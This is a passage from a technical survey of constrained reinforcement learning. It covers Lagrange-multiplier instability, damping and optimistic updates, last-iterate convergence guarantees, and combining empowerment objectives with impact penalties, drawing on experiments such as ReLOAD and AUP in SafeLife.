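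When Cheng and colleagues used the plain Lagrangian, the multiplier was unstable and the policy kept choosing actions with both high reward and high cost. They replaced it with the augmented Lagrangian, which adds curvature near the cost limit. The mathematics is the same as in Platt and Barr's penalty, but applied to actions instead of network parameters. Training became steadier, the policy met the limit much sooner, and the multiplier fell to zero. The trained policies met their cost limits on all the Safety Gym and simulated running tasks tested.

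Adding the same penalty to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with a Gaussian policy, gave no consistent improvement. The paper attributes this to the limited range of behaviour such a policy can represent. Whatever the reason, the augmented Lagrangian can't be assumed to help in every algorithm.

The claim that the extra term leaves the optimal policy unchanged needs a qualification. The term adds (ρ/2)·(Q_c − h)² for actions near or above the limit, where Q_c is the predicted cost of one action, h is the limit and ρ is the strength of the penalty, and this amount is zero only when Q_c equals h. If the multiplier is zero and every action is within the limit, the term disappears and the claim holds. Otherwise, a policy that meets the limit on average by mixing actions below and above it is penalized for those above. That may be desirable for safety, but it makes the problem stricter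 than the original.

### What damping costs

An ordinary multiplier has one setting to tune, its step size. PI control adds a gain, PID adds two, and νPI adds a gain and a memory length. Ramirez and colleagues concede that having to tune such settings for each new problem discourages people from using these methods.

ADRC is supposed to reduce this burden by setting ω automatically, but its other gains still affect the results. In RacecarGoal with PPO, Zhang and colleagues found violation rates of 20, 33 and 70 per cent when one gain was 0.01, 0.1 and 1. All three rates were below the PID baseline's 79 per cent, but they differed from each other by more than PID differed from the ordinary multiplier. Rates also ranged from 33 to 63 per cent when the speed of the moving target was varied over a fivefold range. Setting ω automatically can also go wrong, because it relies on ratios of differences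 between successive cost measurements, and noise can make these ratios very large.

Noise is a problem for any proportional term. If the cost varies by about 50 from episode to episode, an average over ten episodes is typically off by about 16. An integral gain of 0.01 turns that error into a change of 0.16 in the multiplier, which later errors tend to cancel, while a proportional gain of 0.1 turns it into an immediate jump of 1.6. The derivative term is even more sensitive to noise because it depends on the difference between two noisy measurements.

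The usual remedy is to smooth the measurements. Stooke and colleagues applied a moving average with a memory coefficient of 0.95 to the proportional term. If the measurement errors are independent, this reduces them to about a sixth of their original size, but the data in the moving average are then 19 updates old on average. Delay caused the oscillation, so too much smoothing can undo the damping.

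Sohrabi and colleagues' experiments show both sides of this trade-off. They trained a classifier on census data to give positive predictions at the same rate to ten groups defined by race and gender. Without smoothing, noise in the constraints made the multipliers erratic and training unstable. With a smoothing coefficient of ν = 0.99, the largest gap in those rates fell faster than under the ordinary update, though both ended at about 1.7 per cent, and training accuracy was 92.4 per cent instead of 89 per cent. In the iris test, where there was no noise to remove, a coefficient of 0.9 prevented convergence at every step size they tried.

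## When training converges only on average

An ordinary Lagrange multiplier settles only if the Lagrangian's curvature damps its oscillations. If return and cost both change linearly with the policy, there is no curvature, and training can circle the right solution indefinitely while the average of the policies it visits converges to that solution. Many classical guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning apply to this average, but developers normally deploy the last policy.

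### The game without friction

In a min-max game, two players control different inputs of one function, and one player lowers the function while the other raises it. Here the players are the policy and the multiplier. The smallest example is to maximise x while keeping x at or below 1, where x stands for the policy. Written as a minimisation over x, the Lagrangian is

L = −x + λ(x − 1).

Policy updates lower L and multiplier updates raise it. The saddle point is at x = 1 and λ = 1. In terms of the distances u = x − 1 and v = λ − 1, the function is L = uv − 1. Games like this are bilinear, meaning linear in each variable when the other is fixed. With very small steps, the updates become

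u' = −v and v' = u,

so u² + v² never changes. The pair (x, λ) always moves at right angles to the line that joins it to the saddle point. From x = 1.5 and λ = 1, x swings between 0.5 and 1.5 forever.

Real training takes finite steps, so if both players update at the same time, each step follows the tangent of the circle and ends slightly outside it. Each step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps, if λ can go negative. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it.

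The bound λ ≥ 0 limits the growth but doesn't stop the cycling. With the bound and the same step size, x ends up swinging permanently between about −0.3 and 2.1. Its average is about 0.94, which is close to the right answer.

### Alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates

One remedy is to let the players take turns, so that whichever moves second responds to the other's new position. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this keeps the distance bounded when the step size is small enough. In the example, u² + v² − 0.1uv stays constant if the policy moves first, so the path follows an ellipse. The distance varies by only about 5 per cent, but it does not shrink toward zero. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) likewise lists divergence for simultaneous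 updates and a limit cycle for alternating ones.

In constrained training, updating the multiplier and the policy in turn takes no more computation than updating them simultaneously. Sohrabi and colleagues point out that training can update the multiplier first, using the measured violation, then update the policy using the new multiplier and the same measurements.

Alternation helps more when there is some curvature. If the function curves in both players' variables, Zhang and colleagues show that the number of updates needed near the solution grows in proportion to κ for alternating updates and κ² for simultaneous ones. Here κ is the ratio of the problem's largest slope or curvature scale to its smallest curvature. At κ = 100, that means on the order of 100 alternating updates or 10,000 simultaneous ones. A Lagrangian is always linear in the multiplier, so this comparison does not apply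 to it directly. The same paper also shows that if the function curves in only one player's variables, both kinds of update converge geometrically, provided that every change in the other player's variables affects the first player's gradient.

The extragradient method also works without curvature. It takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with that gradient. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, calculate that each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ in a bilinear game. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. But each update needs two gradients, and for a robot that learns only from fresh experience, the second would require a batch of episodes with the trial policy.

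Optimistic updates avoid the second measurement by reusing the previous gradient. If g_k is the current gradient, the step uses

2g_k − g_{k−1} = g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1}).

The bracketed term is the latest change in the gradient, so the update assumes that the change will continue. This turns the path inward.

| Update at η = 0.1 | New gradients per update | Distance from the saddle point after 1,000 updates |
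|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 145 times larger |
| Alternating | 1 | Within about 5 per cent of the start |
| Extragradient | 2 | 145 times smaller |
| Optimistic | 1 | About 160 times smaller |

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) proves that making only the multiplier optimistic, while leaving the policy's learning algorithm alone, is not enough in general, and gives an example that cycles when only one player is optimistic. PID damping also changes only the multiplier, but it can succeed because it can use a larger proportional gain. An optimistic multiplier is a proportional-integral controller whose gains both equal the step size. In the linear example, a proportional gain of 0.1 almost exactly cancels the outward drift of simultaneous updates, which leaves a cycle. A proportional gain of 1 would shrink the distance to the solution by about 5 per cent per step.

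### A limit that only a random policy can meet

Suppose an agent has two actions. Acting has a reward of 1 and an impact of 1, waiting has neither, and the limit on average impact is 0.5. If the agent acts with probability p, its return and its impact are both p, so the Lagrangian (now maximised by the policy) is

p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ.

The best reply is to always act when the multiplier λ is below 1 and to never act when it is above 1. At λ = 1, every policy scores 0.5. The only correct policy is to act half the time, but no value of λ makes it the only best reply. The door example has the same flip at w = 1, where influence and impact cancel.

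Training the policy to completion after each multiplier update makes the swings as large as possible. When λ is just below 1, the policy always acts, so its impact is 1 and λ rises past 1. The policy then never acts, so λ falls again. The average of these policies is close to the right one, although each individual policy is wrong.

A neural network normally controls p through an unbounded parameter θ, for instance p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The Lagrangian is then no longer linear in θ, but its curvature at the saddle point is still zero. The path in continuous time is still a closed loop, so this change of variables adds no damping.

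Training an ordinary agent on the combined reward with the multiplier fixed at its correct value may not produce the right policy, as in the earlier example with three rooms. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that it will, and cite Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

### What an entropy bonus changes

Entropy measures how random a policy is. Adding τ times the entropy to the objective, where τ is a small positive number, gives the two-action agent a unique best reply at every multiplier:

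p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

At τ = 0.1, the agent acts 73 per cent of the time when λ is 0.9, 50 per cent when λ is 1 and 27 per cent when λ is 1.1, so its behaviour now changes gradually with λ instead of switching abruptly.

The multiplier's step size η determines whether the slope is gentle enough. If the policy reaches its best reply before each multiplier update, then close to the solution each update multiplies the error in λ by 1 − η/(4τ). With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the factor is 0.75, so the error shrinks by a quarter each time. With τ = 0.01, it is −1.5, so λ overshoots further with every update. A smaller entropy bonus τ therefore requires a smaller η.

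A larger entropy bonus makes the policy worse at the task. This bias doesn't appear in the two-action case, because the limit alone determines p, but it does appear with a third action, fumbling, which has an impact of 1 and no reward. The best policy never fumbles, but a policy with an entropy bonus sometimes does, which uses up part of the permitted impact. The agent's return is 0.5/(1 + e^(−1/τ)), which is almost exactly 0.5 at τ = 0.1 but only 0.44 at τ = 0.5.

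### Guarantees for a mixture of policies

For T policy updates, a classical result guarantees that picking one of the T policies uniformly at random gives an expected return within some error ε of the best achievable and an expected violation of at most ε. This random choice is called a mixture policy. In the two-action case, an equal mixture of "always act" and "never act" has an average impact of 0.5, as required.

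*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why developers do not use mixtures: storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. If a manufacturer drew one policy for each of 100 two-action robots, about 50 would act all the time and have twice the permitted impact. Drawing a new policy for each episode would even out each robot's total, but half of the episodes would still exceed the limit.

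Averaging the policies' parameters takes much less memory than storing all the policies, but it gives a different policy. Suppose training alternates between θ = 6 and θ = −2. The probabilities of acting are then 99.8 and 11.9 per cent, which average 56 per cent. The average parameter, θ = 2, gives 88 per cent. Moskovitz and colleagues found that parameter averaging failed for a neural network even in a task with two states.

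Parameter averaging has worked better in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Gidel and colleagues tested it on two network designs, scoring the quality of the images. In one design, averaging parameters over the whole run raised the score from 7.90 to 8.47 with extragradient updates and from 7.57 to 8.01 with alternating updates. In the other, it slightly lowered the score with simultaneous updates. These results are weak evidence about constrained agents, because the aim with images is a higher score, whereas a constrained agent's averaged policy must stay at or below a specific cost limit.

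In an unbounded bilinear game, simultaneous updates spiral outward so fast that even their average diverges, according to Gidel and colleagues. With alternating updates, the average converges. In the linear example, its error after 1,000 steps is at most about 2 per cent of the original distance from the solution, and doubling the number of steps halves the error. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) derives a rate of the same form.

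Simultaneous updates also have an average-case guarantee when both players' variables stay within bounds. The error bound has one part that shrinks as the number of updates grows and another that is proportional to the step size and does not shrink with more updates. The average of 0.94 in the bounded linear example is consistent with this.

An average also doesn't show when harm occurs within an episode. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) studies teams of agents that share limited resources. Its guarantee for multipliers bounds the average violation over K episodes at a rate of 1/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. But the multiplier stays fixed during each episode and assigns the same penalty to a given total of resource use, whether it is gradual or all at once. The paper gives no such bound for part of an episode.

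### A multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy

An older line of theory establishes convergence for individual policies by requiring the multiplier to change ever more slowly relative to the policy. The penalty is then nearly fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can approach its best response before the penalty changes much. Each multiplier update is therefore based on a policy that has already responded to the current penalty.

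Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the conditions on the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier. Both must shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must also tend to zero. Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy at update k meet these conditions. By update 10,000, the multiplier's step size is about 2.5 per cent of the policy's.

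That delay can be very long. Under this schedule, a steady violation of 1 raises λ by about 9.8 in the first 10,000 updates. Raising it by one more unit takes about 17,000 further updates, and the policy violates the limit throughout.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best policy. It guarantees only convergence to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the cost satisfies it. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on the force its motors apply. Using no force satisfies the limit, so the assumption is plausible if training can always reach such a policy. It would fail if training could get stuck on a policy that exceeds the limit, where no small change would reduce the force.

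The experiments applied the method to six simulated robots, each with a limit of 25 per cent on average motor torque. Three finished slightly above the limit, at 25.2, 26.0 and 26.7 per cent. Two finished just below it, and a four-legged robot finished at 15.2 per cent. These results are close enough to be useful, but they are not the exact compliance the theory describes after infinitely many updates.

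Updating the multiplier more slowly cannot make training settle in the plain two-action case. The usual convergence argument requires the policy's best response to change gradually with the multiplier, but here it jumps from always acting to never acting. Adding an entropy bonus makes the change gradual.

Some algorithms need the separation for only part of training. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separate predictors estimate reward and cost, and the multiplier combines their estimates only when the agents choose actions. The predictors' convergence therefore doesn't depend on how fast the multiplier changes, but the policy must still settle before the multiplier changes again.

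*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises this approach as sensitive to its settings and usually hard to tune. It also objects to guarantees that hold only in the limit of infinitely many updates, since the policy could oscillate or overshoot for any finite time before converging.

### ReLOAD

Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent (ReLOAD) makes both the policy and the multiplier optimistic. The policy update replaces the predicted value q_k of each action, which combines reward and penalty, with 2q_k − q_{k−1}. The multiplier update does the same with the measured cost v_k:

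λ ← max(0, λ + η(2v_k − v_{k−1} − d)).

As with PID control, λ can fall while the cost is still above the limit d, if the cost is dropping quickly enough.

With a neural network, each gradient comes from a different batch of experience, so subtracting the previous stored gradient from the current one gives a difference that partly reflects the change of batch. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the current batch. It also limits how far each update can change the policy.

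Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges when the algorithm works directly with how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. In those terms, return and cost are linear and the set of possible policies is convex. The theorem gives no convergence rate for this case. It also does not cover the deep version, which updates a network instead of visit frequencies. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming.

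The first experiment used a two-state task in which reward equals cost and the cost limit is 0.5, the same conflict as in the two-action case. When the algorithm stored a value for every state and action, ReLOAD converged, while the ordinary method oscillated and only its average converged. With neural networks, ReLOAD came close to the saddle point, with some noise. The version without a limit on policy changes did not converge.

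In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Moskovitz and colleagues added a cost for time spent in the three leftmost columns, with a limit that allows about one trip there per episode. The ordinary agent alternated between catching the ball but staying too long on the left, and ignoring every ball that fell there. ReLOAD learned to wait on the right until the last moment, then cross over to catch the ball.

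Larger tests used simulated robots with limits on height, speed or joint torque. An ordinary agent that had to walk below a set height usually ended training either lying on the floor or walking normally, while ReLOAD produced a kneeling walk. The ordinary method's curve looked stable when averaged over seeds, and its swings were visible only in individual runs.

The main comparison covered five combinations of robot and constraint, chosen because they made standard agents oscillate. Each experiment used eight seeds, and the score was the final reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD scored higher on average than ordinary multipliers, PID control and, as expected from the two-action example, a fixed weight set to the estimated optimal multiplier. The results show how well ReLOAD handles oscillation, but because the tasks were selected for it, they don't show how often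 it arises.

The Real-World RL Suite, an existing benchmark, was less revealing. Moskovitz and colleagues found that its constraint limits were so extreme that either the reward or the constraint dominated, which avoids oscillation. ReLOAD still did at least as well as the alternatives on nearly all of these tasks, and better on the hardest ones.

### How fast the last policy converges

Ding and colleagues prove convergence rates for two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same time with the same step size. The first, RPG-PD, adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a term (τ/2)·λ² that discourages large multipliers. Together, these terms give the game a unique saddle point and the curvature it otherwise lacks.

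The multiplier term moves the solution past the limit. In the two-action case, the new saddle point has p = 0.5 + τλ, so the agent acts about 60 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1 and about 51 per cent at τ = 0.01. Tightening the limit in the formula compensates for this. At τ = 0.1, setting it to 0.4 gives exactly p = 0.5. Ding and colleagues also tighten the limit this way to guarantee that the final policy does not violate the original limit.

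RPG-PD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring both the loss of return and the constraint violation below ε. Halving ε therefore takes about 64 times as many updates.

The second method, OPG-PD, is optimistic and needs only about log²(1/ε) updates. But its proof assumes that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The guaranteed speed also includes the cube of the smallest starting probability as a factor, which is one billionth when there are 1,000 equally likely starting states.

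In a small experiment, an ordinary method oscillated and ended up violating the constraint. OPG-PD met the constraint with the highest return, and RPG-PD's return was slightly lower because of its regularization. PID control barely oscillated but had a much lower return. All the methods used the same step size, so the experiment does not show how a well-tuned PID controller would compare.

Lu and colleagues' more recent analysis removes the assumption about starting states. Their algorithm repeatedly runs K policy updates with an entropy bonus, then one update to the multiplier λ that also shrinks it slightly. At the end, it fixes the multiplier and trains the policy once more. This is safe here because the entropy bonus makes the best policy for a fixed multiplier unique.

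However, the multiplier has to be very accurate. In the two-action case with τ = 0.01, λ must be within about 0.0004 of its correct value for p to be within 0.01 of its own. This sensitivity is one reason why reaching a small final error takes so many updates.

The table gives the order of the number of policy updates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Updates for an error of ε | At ε = 0.1 |
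|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 |
| The same after training the first policy closely | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| The same with K = 2 | 1/ε^2.75 | 560 |
| Lu and colleagues, policy almost fully trained each time | 1/ε² | 100 |

These are upper bounds with different hidden constants, so they don't predict actual training times, but they do show how the training needed grows with the accuracy required. Extra policy updates help in theory because each multiplier update then uses a more accurate measure of how the policy responds to the multiplier. A good starting policy helps because later policies only have to adjust to small changes in the multiplier.

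Lu and colleagues also compared their K = 1 method with ReLOAD, RPG-PD and three others on a small task, using a grid search to tune every method. Their method approached the best return and zero constraint violation fastest, without oscillating. They leave large control tasks to future work.

### Assumptions that fail for deep networks

The guarantees for visit frequencies depend on the game being linear or convex. A deep policy is a nonlinear function of millions of parameters, so its Lagrangian is generally non-convex in those parameters. Gidel and colleagues note that their own convergence results depend on a property called monotonicity, which neural networks also break. Gradient steps on a network may stop at a local optimum or circle a point that does not solve the original problem.

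The stronger convergence rates for the last policy apply to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each action in each state, and to log-linear policies, which combine fixed features with adjustable weights. For log-linear policies, Ding and colleagues require the approximation error to shrink like ε⁸, while Lu and colleagues require about ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the error must be about one part in 100 million for the first result and one in 10,000 for the second. A deep network learns its own features and has no known error bound of this kind.

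The main rates of Lu and colleagues also assume exact knowledge of the value of each action under the current policy. Deep reinforcement learning uses a second network to estimate these values from limited experience, and that network may lag behind the policy. The paper's appendix allows for estimation error but assumes the error is bounded.

Both analyses assume that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, which limits how large the correct multiplier can be. This assumption can hold for a deep network, and Ding and colleagues note that one can check it by training on the cost alone. If that run finds such a policy, the assumption holds, but a failed run might only mean that training got stuck.

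The proofs also assume a fixed reward for each state and action, which makes return linear in visit frequencies. Empowerment has no such fixed reward, because it depends on how well future states distinguish the agent's skills, and this changes as the skills change. The theorems therefore do not directly cover an agent trained on empowerment under an impact limit, even if the agent uses a table instead of a network.

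## Training when the influence objective and the impact measure are both learned

An empowerment reward changes during training because the discriminator that computes it is still learning. If the impact measure also relies on learned estimates, it changes too, and the policy and the multiplier have to adjust to both.

### One round of the loop

Suppose an agent maximises empowerment under a limit on an AUP-style impact measure, with a Lagrange multiplier as the penalty weight. This combination is hypothetical, but each part comes from a published method. One round of training would have five steps:

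1. The agent picks skills at random and runs a batch of episodes.
2. The discriminator trains on those episodes to identify the skill from the starting state and a later state. This determines which outcomes count as different.
3. Other networks update their estimates of impact, such as the attainable value of each auxiliary goal.
4. The multiplier rises if the estimated impact is above the limit and falls if it is below.
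5. The policy takes gradient steps toward states that identify its skill, minus the penalty.

The new policy then reaches different states, where the discriminator and the impact networks have had little training, so their errors are likely to be largest there. Both also lag behind the policy. The discriminator reflects the skills as they were in its training episodes, and the impact networks need many updates to fit new data. The multiplier lags even behind a directly measured cost, and here it responds to an estimate that is also out of date.

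A small example shows how the reward can change without any change in behaviour. An agent has two skills and picks each half the time. With the first it leaves a vase alone, and with the second it breaks the vase with probability r. Each break has an impact of 1. An untrained discriminator gives both skills a probability of 1/2 whatever happens, so breaking the vase earns nothing. A well-trained one identifies the second skill with certainty from a broken vase, but gives it a probability of only (1 − r)/(2 − r) if the vase is intact. When the agent follows the second skill, breaking the vase therefore earns

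log₂[(2 − r)/(1 − r)]

bits more than leaving it intact. This is 1.08 bits at r = 0.1, 1.58 at r = 0.5 and 3.46 at r = 0.9.

If the limit on average impact is 0.25, r has to be 0.5. At that value, the multiplier that balances reward and penalty is 0 before the discriminator learns and 1.58 afterwards, so the multiplier has to change as the discriminator learns.

The balance is also unstable. If r drifts above 0.5, the reward for each break exceeds 1.58 bits, which pushes r higher until the multiplier rises enough to stop it. This feedback acts as negative friction in the spring equation for multipliers. A proportional gain would have to exceed about 3.85 to damp it, even if the discriminator kept up perfectly.

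The instability arises because mutual information favours extreme policies. An agent with many skills could meet a limit on average impact by always breaking the vase with some skills and never with others. Its impact would then presumably change in jumps, as whole skills switched between the two behaviours.

### METRA's own constraint

Mutual information also ignores distance. Two skills that end a centimetre apart count as fully distinct if the discriminator can separate them, so agents often learn static poses and explore very little. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces distinguishability with distance, measured by the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another.

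METRA trains an encoder φ that turns each state, which may be a camera image, into a point in a space with few dimensions. A skill z is a direction in that space. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is its progress in the chosen direction. The encoder could raise this reward without limit by stretching the space, so METRA requires ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart. Points in the space can then be no further apart than the number of steps between their states.

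A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the requirement. In each round, the encoder is updated first, to increase the average of

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z + λ · min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²).

The multiplier then moves to reduce the second term, so it rises when steps are too long. The policy is updated last. The constant ε limits how much short steps can offset long ones. If ε were 0.001, it would take 210 short steps to offset one step of length 1.1.

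This constraint applies to the encoder and does not limit how much the agent changes its surroundings. An impact limit would need a second multiplier, μ, with the policy maximising its progress minus μ times the impact. The two multipliers would interact. If λ were too low for a while and the encoder stretched every step by 20 per cent, the influence reward and the μ needed to enforce the same limit would both rise by 20 per cent. Rescaling the gradients to equal length, as Stooke and colleagues did, would cancel a uniform stretch but not a change in which directions the encoder stretches most. These effects follow from the formulas, but no experiment has tested them.

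METRA would also change which kinds of damage are rewarded. Breaking a vase can add one bit of empowerment, but under METRA, breaking it in one step can earn no more reward than one step of walking can. Damage that takes many steps, such as pushing all the furniture to one end of a room, could still earn a large reward.

### What an empowerment-trained representation leaves out

An impact measure could also use the encoder, for instance by comparing the encoded state with the encoded baseline. Whether this would work depends on which information the encoder keeps.

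Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts. The first is what the agent's actions affect, such as the robot's position. The second is what the agent can't affect but which affects what it can do, such as ice on the floor. The third, such as clouds outside a window, neither responds to the agent nor affects what it can control. The main theorem shows that at least one empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores the third part, because the clouds carry no information about which skill the agent followed and reacting to them can't widen the range of outcomes it can produce. If the policies and the representation also carry no unnecessary information, the representation leaves out the clouds. It can still include the ice, even though the agent can't control it.

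Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to each of METRA's observations in three environments: a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera. The learned representation varied at least about 1,000 times more with the relevant features than with the noise. In the maze, enlarging the networks did not make the representation sensitive to the noise, even though training did not explicitly penalise unnecessary information.

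Leaving the clouds out of an impact measure should not make it worse, because the agent cannot affect them. It might even make the measure more stable, since random changes in the background would no longer add noise to the measured impact. This is an inference, as Bastankhah and colleagues did not build an impact measure.

The greater risk is that the representation also omits something the agent can affect. Bastankhah and colleagues learn separate representations for starting states and outcomes, and prove that in some environments, even together, these miss features relevant to control. They can guarantee that nothing relevant is missing if the relevant part of the environment is deterministic and any two of its states can be reached from some shared starting state in the same fixed number of steps. A room where a knock breaks a vase only some of the time would not meet the requirement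 of determinism.

The theorem also describes skills that already maximise empowerment. Early in training, an agent that has never broken a vase has produced no data in which the vase's condition helps to identify a skill. An encoder trained on that data could omit the vase, so the first breaks would incur no penalty. Once the encoder began to represent the vase, measured impact would jump even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same, and the multiplier would respond only after the damage was done.

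### Difficulties in recent empowerment training

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reported empowerment training in much larger environments than before. The method uses two policies. The first takes the agent to a state from which it can carry out many different skills, and the second carries out one of them. The second policy's reward comes from a classifier that identifies the skill from its outcome. The first policy's reward is the second policy's estimated value, so errors in the classifier affect both policies.

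In Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to Minecraft, agents consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements without being rewarded for them. They gathered wood, made tools, killed enemies and, early in training, built shelters. A general impact regularizer would probably penalise most of this behaviour, so the game would be a natural place to test the two objectives together.

The training needed several safeguards. In a continuous environment, the classifier can identify skills from tiny movements, so an agent that barely moves can get a high empowerment estimate. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that a state in such an environment can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost useless for later tasks. One safeguard in *Scaling Empowered Agents* is to add random noise to the states in the classifier's training data, so that differences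 smaller than the noise no longer count toward the estimate.

The classifier also cannot learn from very old episodes, because they show what earlier versions of the skills did. In the runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the classifier's memory held 3,334 episodes, or at most about 1.3 million steps, while the policies and their value networks used a memory of 10 million steps. An impact estimate trained on the larger memory would therefore reflect an older mixture of behaviour than the influence reward does.

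The reward formula changed on a schedule. For the first 30 per cent of training, it left out a correction that makes the classifier's score a valid estimate of information, because the correction discourages exploration. The correction came in gradually over the next 50 per cent and applied in full for the final 20 per cent. In Craftax-Classic, applying the correction from the start led to far fewer achievements. Omitting it throughout led to more than nine achievements but did not give a valid empowerment estimate. Because the reward changes during training, a multiplier tuned in the first phase would probably be wrong for the last.

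Finally, the experimenters chose by hand which variables to measure empowerment over. In Craftax-Classic, they used only the agent's inventory, because control over health could include skills that reduce it. With the four-legged robot, the agent learned to approach and kick a ball when they measured empowerment over the ball's position, but learned to go to the middle of the arena when they measured it over the whole state. The choice of variables can therefore change how much the influence objective conflicts with an impact limit.

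*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) avoids a reward that changes during training by estimating empowerment from recorded data and then freezing the estimator. Existing methods adapted poorly to this setting. One gave nearly every state the maximum possible value, another was noisy, and a third produced virtually unbounded estimates. Live training can correct such errors through new experience, which a fixed dataset doesn't provide.

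Their own estimator gave plausible maps, with high empowerment at maze junctions and low in dead ends. But adding the estimate directly to the reward can keep an agent in a high-empowerment state when it should move on. They therefore rewarded actions according to the highest empowerment reached anywhere in the episode, so the agent lost no reward by leaving a good state. This bonus improved learning over the basic method in five combinations of task and dataset and did about as well in the others.

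A frozen estimator gives every state a fixed empowerment value, so one fewer quantity changes during training. It would also fit the convergence proofs better, because they assume fixed rewards. But it cannot account for new kinds of control that the agent discovers later.

### A frozen impact measure in SafeLife

The best evidence on freezing an impact measure comes from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They applied AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of possible states. That is too many to learn values for random rewards defined state by state, so they learned a single auxiliary reward in stages:

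- For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random. An autoencoder, a network that compresses observations and reconstructs them, learned to summarise each one as a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
- For the next million steps, a second network learned how much auxiliary reward the agent could obtain after each action.
- For the last 3.9 million steps, this network stayed frozen while a new policy trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The penalty weight rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

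Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually to avoid an early collapse to inaction.

They compared AUP, which was trained with PPO, to PPO without a penalty. They also tested the simpler penalty on changed cells that Wainwright and Eckersley had used. Side effects here mean damage to green patterns.

| Task | AUP reward, relative to PPO | AUP side effects, relative to PPO | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
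|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy static levels | Higher | 28% | Less reward, also few side effects |
| Remove patterns, static levels | About the same | About 75% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Create patterns, static levels with more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Create patterns, levels with random spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward |

In two of the four tasks, AUP reduced side effects and increased reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent toward useful behaviour early on. They accept that avoiding side effects may reduce the best achievable reward, but a partly trained policy can still improve on both measures.

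The size of the benefit varied. In a separate set of runs on the easy levels, AUP kept 98 per cent of PPO's reward but had just over half of its side effects, up from 28 per cent in the main experiment. Results depended on which levels the program generated, and the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. AUP also worked poorly with more than two auxiliary rewards, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

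Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving. Errors in the learned values may contribute to this collapse. If the value estimates for acting and for doing nothing have independent, normally distributed errors, each with standard deviation σ, the absolute difference between the estimates averages about 1.13σ even for a harmless action. For doing nothing, the difference is exactly zero because the two estimates are the same number. Estimation error therefore penalises every action except doing nothing. This follows from the formula, but Turner and colleagues did not measure it.

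Because the auxiliary network was frozen, the same action in the same state always had the same measured impact. The policy could learn from a penalty that changed only through its scheduled weight, and its new behaviour did not alter the impact measure.

However, the measure depends on the data used to train the networks before the policy started to learn. The autoencoder was trained only on random movement, with 12,500 steps in each of the eight standard levels. A skilled agent may create patterns that random movement almost never produces, and the frozen values for those patterns are guesses. For the spawner levels, Turner and colleagues reduced this problem by training the autoencoder and the auxiliary network on levels with and without spawners.

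The gap would probably be larger for an agent rewarded for influence, because it would keep finding new states to control. Periodically retraining the auxiliary network would update the measure, but each update could change the measured impact abruptly and leave the multiplier at the wrong value. Turner and colleagues propose learning the auxiliary values and the policy simultaneously in future work, which would keep the measure current but bring back the full feedback loop.

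### Skill discovery with a safety limit

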